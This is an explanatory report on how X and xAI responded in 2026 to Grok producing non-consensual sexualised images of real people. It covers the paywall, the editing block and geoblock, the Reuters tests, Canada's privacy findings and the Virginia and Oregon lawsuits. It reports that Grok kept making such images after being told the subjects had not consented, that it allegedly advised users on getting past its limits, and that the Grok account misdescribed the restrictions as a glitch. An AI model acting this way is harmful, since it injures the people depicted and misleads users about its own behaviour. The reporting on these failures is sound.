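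The paywall should not be credited with all of this drop, and may have caused little of it. A paywall reduces the number of images, but AI Forensics measured the share that were revealing. If paying and non-paying users had wanted such images equally often, excluding non-payers would have left the share at 53%. For the paywall alone to have cut it to 10%, only about 10% of paying users' images could have been revealing beforehand, compared with about 65% of everyone else's. Nothing in the evidence suggests a difference that large, and St. Clair's experience counts against it.

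The filter is a more plausible explanation, because it refused the requests that would have raised the share. In those same days, the companies also searched for offending posts and suspended some users, and xAI refined its content-screening software. People may also have tired of the craze, or become nervous once ministers began talking about prosecution. AI Forensics has not published daily figures that would separate these causes, and concluded only that X had put "some safeguards" in place.

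In March, X Corp. told the Canadian commissioner that its measures together had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, a result less favourable to the company than its critics' figures. The commissioner replied that it was unclear what total had been halved. The two results may be compatible, because a bikini picture doesn't necessarily violate X's rules and a company that searches harder finds more violations. Neither result separates the effect of charging from that of the other measures.

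Neither figure covers standalone Grok, where images were still free and the filter did not apply until 14 January. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it involved people who might have been minors, and AI Forensics reported that material to French regulators. On 20 January it wrote that Grok could still produce sexualised images of individuals. These findings do not show how many users moved to standalone Grok after the paywall, but X users could make more explicit images there without paying.

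### From the Grok account to Grok Imagine

X confirmed the paywall on 14 January, in the same statement that announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothing. According to TechSpot, X's safety team wrote that only paid subscribers could now create and edit images through the Grok account on X. The chatbot's message had already covered both functions, so the statement mainly made the restriction official. Some readers again thought it applied to all of Grok. The Washington Times (2026) reported that X was restricting image creation with Grok "at all" to subscribers, then found on 15 January that free users could still alter pictures with the "Edit image" button.

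Two months later, around 19–20 March, users of standalone Grok without a subscription found that they could no longer make images or short videos with Grok Imagine, according to CTech's *New Grok Imagine limits spark user fury*. Even new accounts were prompted to buy SuperGrok, xAI's own subscription. xAI made no formal announcement, and the explanation again came from the Grok account, which apologised for a "video quota glitch" and blamed "high demand" for "temporary tuning". An xAI employee then wrote on X that Imagine was paid-only "in the near term" and gave no date for free access to return, according to LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers* (2026). The loss of free access was therefore deliberate, and anyone relying on the Grok account's explanation would have underestimated the restriction, whereas in January they would have overestimated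 it.

The reason for the March change is also in dispute. The public explanation was user growth, and Musk had said earlier that free access would be temporary. But xAI told the Canadian commissioner that the same restriction was one of its new measures against abusive images. Both reasons may be true, but the demand explanation fits the details better. Paying subscribers complained that xAI had cut their quotas too, some by as much as 80%, to about ten videos every eight hours. xAI already had these customers' payment details, so limiting their use does little to identify abusers, but it saves a lot of computing power.

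This restriction was much more serious than January's because it closed the main free alternative, but it was not total. xAI told the commissioner that it had barred non-paying users from generating images and videos in standalone Grok's Imagine tab, but had only limited how much they could generate in the Chat tab.

The paywall appears to have remained in place into the autumn. On 12 October the company merged its subscriptions with X's. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) describes the new plans, including a free one with limited daily access to Grok. The next day 24matins' *Grok* (2026), a French guide to the plans, reported that the image and video functions still required payment, apart from occasional free extras. The software directory page *Grok Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, checked against the company's price list on 5 November, listed Imagine in the cheapest paid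 plan and only "limited chat and agent requests" in the free one. That paid plan costs $8 a month, the same as the subscription that let people keep generating pictures by tagging Grok in January.

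## Blocking the editing of real people into revealing clothing

On the evening of 14 January, X's safety team announced limits on the images Grok would produce, in addition to the existing limit on who could request them. It said the Grok account would no longer allow "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis" for any user anywhere, including paying subscribers. It also promised a geoblock to stop all users from using Grok to "generate images of real people in bikinis" or other skimpy clothing. The geoblock would cover the Grok account and Grok in X, but only in places where such images are illegal.

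Many readers could not tell the two apart. The Record's *Elon Musk’s X says it will block Grok from making sexual images* quoted both and said it was unclear which ability X had removed and which it had only geoblocked. Kurtenbach's report for the Associated Press combined the two, saying that Grok would stop making these edits "in places where that is illegal", which made the editing block look narrower than it was.

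### Editing, generating and the geoblock

Editing starts from an existing photograph, which the user uploads or points to, while generating an image from scratch starts from a written description. To generate a recognisable picture of a real person, a model must already have learned what that person looks like, which is likely for a film star but unlikely for a student who has posted a few holiday pictures. For private individuals, blocking editing therefore mattered far more than blocking generation.

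However, editing a picture with Grok also generates one, and X did not say whether it meant "generate" to include edits. If it did, the geoblock also stopped edits in Grok in X, but only in some countries. If it did not, X had promised nothing about edits in Grok in X. Under either reading, the restrictions in the statement did not prevent someone in a country where the pictures are legal from using Grok in X to put a stranger in a bikini.

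| Route | Editing a photograph of a real person | Generating a real person from text |
|---|---|---|
| Grok account | Blocked everywhere | Blocked where illegal |
| Grok in X | Blocked where illegal, or not covered | Blocked where illegal |
| "Edit image" button and standalone Grok | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

X did not name the places where it considered the images illegal. American federal law on intimate images covers only those showing nudity or sexual conduct, so a geoblock based on it would still allow bikini pictures of adults. The day after the announcement, the Associated Press got images of people in bikinis using a free account based in California.

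A geoblock also depends on where the user is, so a user in a permissive country could still make an image of a woman in Britain. In X's defence, Ofcom had said when it opened its investigation that platforms could protect people in Britain without stopping users elsewhere from seeing the material, and a national regulator can hardly demand much more. But the geoblock restricted making images, which Ofcom's statement about viewing them did not address.

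The statement's omission of standalone Grok is harder to explain. xAI later told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that on 14 January it had extended the Grok account's filter against sexualised deepfakes to Grok in X and standalone Grok, for all users. If so, the company had done considerably more than it announced, despite having good reason to publicise its efforts. One possible explanation is that the filter targeted more explicit material than the bikinis and underwear mentioned in the statement. Tests of standalone Grok suggest that the filter blocked little.

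### Musk's rule on imaginary adults

The same day, Musk posted that Grok, with its adult content setting on, was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)" (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). He compared this to what R-rated films show on Apple TV, called it "the de facto standard in America" and said it would vary elsewhere with local law.

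The distinction is reasonable, because a topless picture of someone who does not exist violates nobody's consent, and plenty of legal entertainment contains topless scenes. Although the rule does not mention bikinis, it is stricter than the geoblock in one respect, because it rules out nudity for real people even where the law might permit it.

The rule is harder to apply, because a convincing AI-generated face can look the same as a photograph of a living person. A cautious developer would treat every uploaded photograph as showing a real person. The most informative test of the January measures removed this difficulty, because the testers told Grok that the people were real and had not consented.

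### What testers could still make

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked it to show the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and invented stories in which the pictures belonged to friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented. They tested first on 14–16 January, as X was announcing the changes, and again on 27–28 January. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carried the report, gives these results:

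| Reuters test | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 cases in January's first round where Grok produced the images, the reporters had also warned it that the subject was particularly vulnerable. In 17 of the 45, they had said the images would be used to degrade the person. One London reporter told Grok that a male colleague was shy and would not want to see himself in a bikini, and Grok made the picture. When the reporter then said the colleague had been abused as a child and asked for something more embarrassing, Grok produced two more.

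The fall from 82% to 67% may be due to chance. With samples this small, a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in ten even if Grok had not changed. X and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked whether they had changed anything between the two rounds.

Grok produced no sexualised image of the subject in 24 of the 98 attempts, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven of those. In others it gave no response or a generic error, or drew a different person who was apparently AI-generated. The substitution would fit Musk's rule that an imaginary person is acceptable, but it could equally be a fault.

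ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined identical or nearly identical prompts, usually with a warning about consent, so the industry was well able to refuse such requests. These reporters had stated the lack of consent outright, which may have made their requests easier to refuse than disguised ones.

Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts in its test, and Grok did not produce any, so the results do not show that Grok was still making the images that American federal law most clearly forbids. Reuters also found that the Grok account was no longer posting sexualised pictures in the same numbers. The editing block covered that account and, together with the filter and paywall already in place, seems to have made a real difference there. But Reuters showed that people could still make the pictures in private conversations with the chatbot.

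Other tests in January had similar results. WIRED used free accounts on the Grok website in Britain and the United States to remove clothing from photographs of men. Bouchaud of AI Forensics told the magazine that the website could still produce photorealistic nudity that Grok in X would not. This is hard to reconcile with xAI's statement that it had applied the same measures to both. On 26 January CBS News reported that it could still edit images of real people to show them in bikinis, using both Grok in X with a verified account and the free standalone app.

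The British results raise doubts about the geoblock in particular. Britain was an obvious place to apply it because the country's definition of an intimate image includes underwear, yet a reporter in London got bikini pictures of a colleague. X may have judged that a bikini fell outside British law, or the reporter may have used standalone Grok, which the geoblock did not cover.

### Governments that accepted the changes and those that did not

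Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines all blocked Grok in January and restored access by early February after receiving commitments about safeguards. This was the best official outcome for the companies, but it is weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because in the last week of January Grok was still producing most of the pictures Reuters requested.

American state officials wanted xAI to do more. The California Attorney General sent his cease and desist letter on 16 January, two days after X's statement. A week later, Maryland's Anthony Brown and a bipartisan group of 33 attorneys general demanded that xAI take further action to stop Grok from generating non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* (2026).

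### The Canadian verdict on the safeguards

In June 2026, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published a more detailed examination of the measures than any other authority had, and found the initial response insufficient. X Corp. claimed it had halved violations but gave no baseline, and the commissioner found that people could still make and share non-consensual sexualised deepfakes on X. xAI provided no figures on whether its measures had worked in standalone Grok.

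The commissioner also called the response untimely, because the first technical measures had taken more than ten days. X Corp., however, wrote in a privacy assessment updated in March that the incident "evidences the effectiveness of this incident response protocol". The protocol may have helped to contain the abuse once the companies introduced filters, but by then the Grok account had posted millions of sexualised images.

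After seeing the commissioner's preliminary findings, xAI described further safeguards, besides its limits on non-paying users:

- better detection of requests to remove or alter clothing, and of images of minors
- updated real-time monitoring
- proactive checks of social media sites for content that breaks its rules
- a system, still in development, that would take the context of a request into account

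The last item might address the failure that Reuters exposed. A filter that checks only for forbidden words could allow a request for a purple bikini, which is harmless in itself, and miss the sentence saying that the woman had not given permission. A system that processed the two together could refuse the request because she had not given permission.

The commissioner called the additions encouraging but unproven, and pointed out that the companies had described future improvements. They had said that the safeguards "will improve" xAI's ability to detect problems and that xAI "aims to improve" prevention over time. The commissioner therefore recorded the complaint as well-founded and not resolved.

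The companies accepted most of the commissioner's recommendations but rejected the most drastic, which was to suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show that the safeguards were sufficient. They replied that a suspension was not warranted given what they had already done. Under this law the commissioner can only recommend measures, not order them, so Grok Imagine stayed available.

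The companies had some grounds for refusing, since a suspension would have taken the tool away from everyone who used it for ordinary pictures, and nobody can guarantee that an image generator will never be misused. But the recommendation called for proof that the safeguards were sufficient and did not explicitly demand that they be perfect. The companies were asking the commissioner to accept the safeguards before they had supplied that proof.

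The companies did agree to an annual audit by an independent third party, covering the Grok account, Grok in X and standalone Grok, with statistics on how well the safeguards work. They also agreed to document regular monitoring for deepfakes that get past the safeguards, and to create a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in new products. Both were due within six months, or by about 11 December 2026 if counted from the date of the findings. The companies also promised quarterly reports with metrics and supporting evidence. If they keep these commitments, the commissioner should eventually have the baseline that X Corp. left out in March.

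### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

When Reuters published its results, Wayne Unger, a law professor at Quinnipiac University, said that the Federal Trade Commission could pursue xAI for unfair or deceptive practices but that states were more likely to act. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon filed separate, coordinated lawsuits under their consumer protection laws. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX over Grok’s sexual deepfakes* that they were the first states to sue over the images, and that SpaceX had told investors in October that Virginia was considering legal action.

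Both suits name SpaceX, X Corp. and the companies formerly called xAI. They allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safety, with the January announcement as part of the evidence. Rankin reported that Virginia calls X's statements about the editing block "false, deceptive or misleading" because people could still make non-consensual sexualised images with the standalone app and website. Virginia also alleges that the companies were slow to act when users openly shared ways around the limits.

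The states also object to broader assurances. X had declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that the suits allege Grok can still produce such images, despite Musk's assurances to the contrary, and even gives users advice on getting past its limits. However, Popular AI reports that tests by Virginia's investigators shortly before the filing had inconsistent results.

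Virginia also criticises how xAI designed Grok. Its complaint cites Grok's published system prompt, the model's standing instructions, which told it to "assume good intent" and to treat words such as "teenage" or "girl" as not necessarily meaning a minor. In the Oregon Department of Justice's announcement, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), Attorney General Dan Rayfield said that the company "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards".

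| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Richmond Circuit Court | Multnomah County Circuit Court |
| Main claims | Misrepresented safeguards and their enforcement; concealed risks | Misleading assurances; undisclosed defects; unconscionable to offer Grok without adequate safeguards |
| Maximum penalty per wilful violation | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| Other remedies sought | Injunction, restitution, return of gains | Injunction, return of gains |

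The companies could answer that X promised only that the Grok account would stop making these edits, and that the tests with the worst results for Grok mostly concerned other routes. Read literally, the promise may have been largely true. But X Corp.'s own figure weakens that defence, because a fall of about half in violations "by Grok" means that about half remained.

The states' better argument is probably about the impression the statement gave. Few people who use X know that the "Edit image" button sends them to a different service, and someone deciding whether to post a photograph would care little which part of Grok a stranger might use to edit it. Journalists, too, seem to have thought the promise was broader than its wording, since they wrote headlines announcing that X would block Grok from making sexual images. Oregon has a further advantage because its claim that offering Grok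 without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful does not depend on what X announced in January.

Much of the evidence in both complaints comes from news reports, and no court has ruled on the allegations. The size of any penalty would depend heavily on how the courts count violations. Oregon wants each misleading statement, omission or unconscionable tactic counted separately.

### The British and European investigations

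Ofcom called the January changes a "welcome development", but after the Reuters tests it said it was still investigating X as a matter of "the highest priority". In October Ofcom (2026) published another update on the Grok investigation, along with news of X's first quarterly report on how it handles hate and terror content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that X was responding faster to that content but Ofcom was still concerned.

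The European Commission was more guarded from the start, saying of X's announcement, "We will carefully assess these changes." It opened its own investigation on 26 January. On 3 December, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still described that investigation as a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing law on online platforms. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect the same week.
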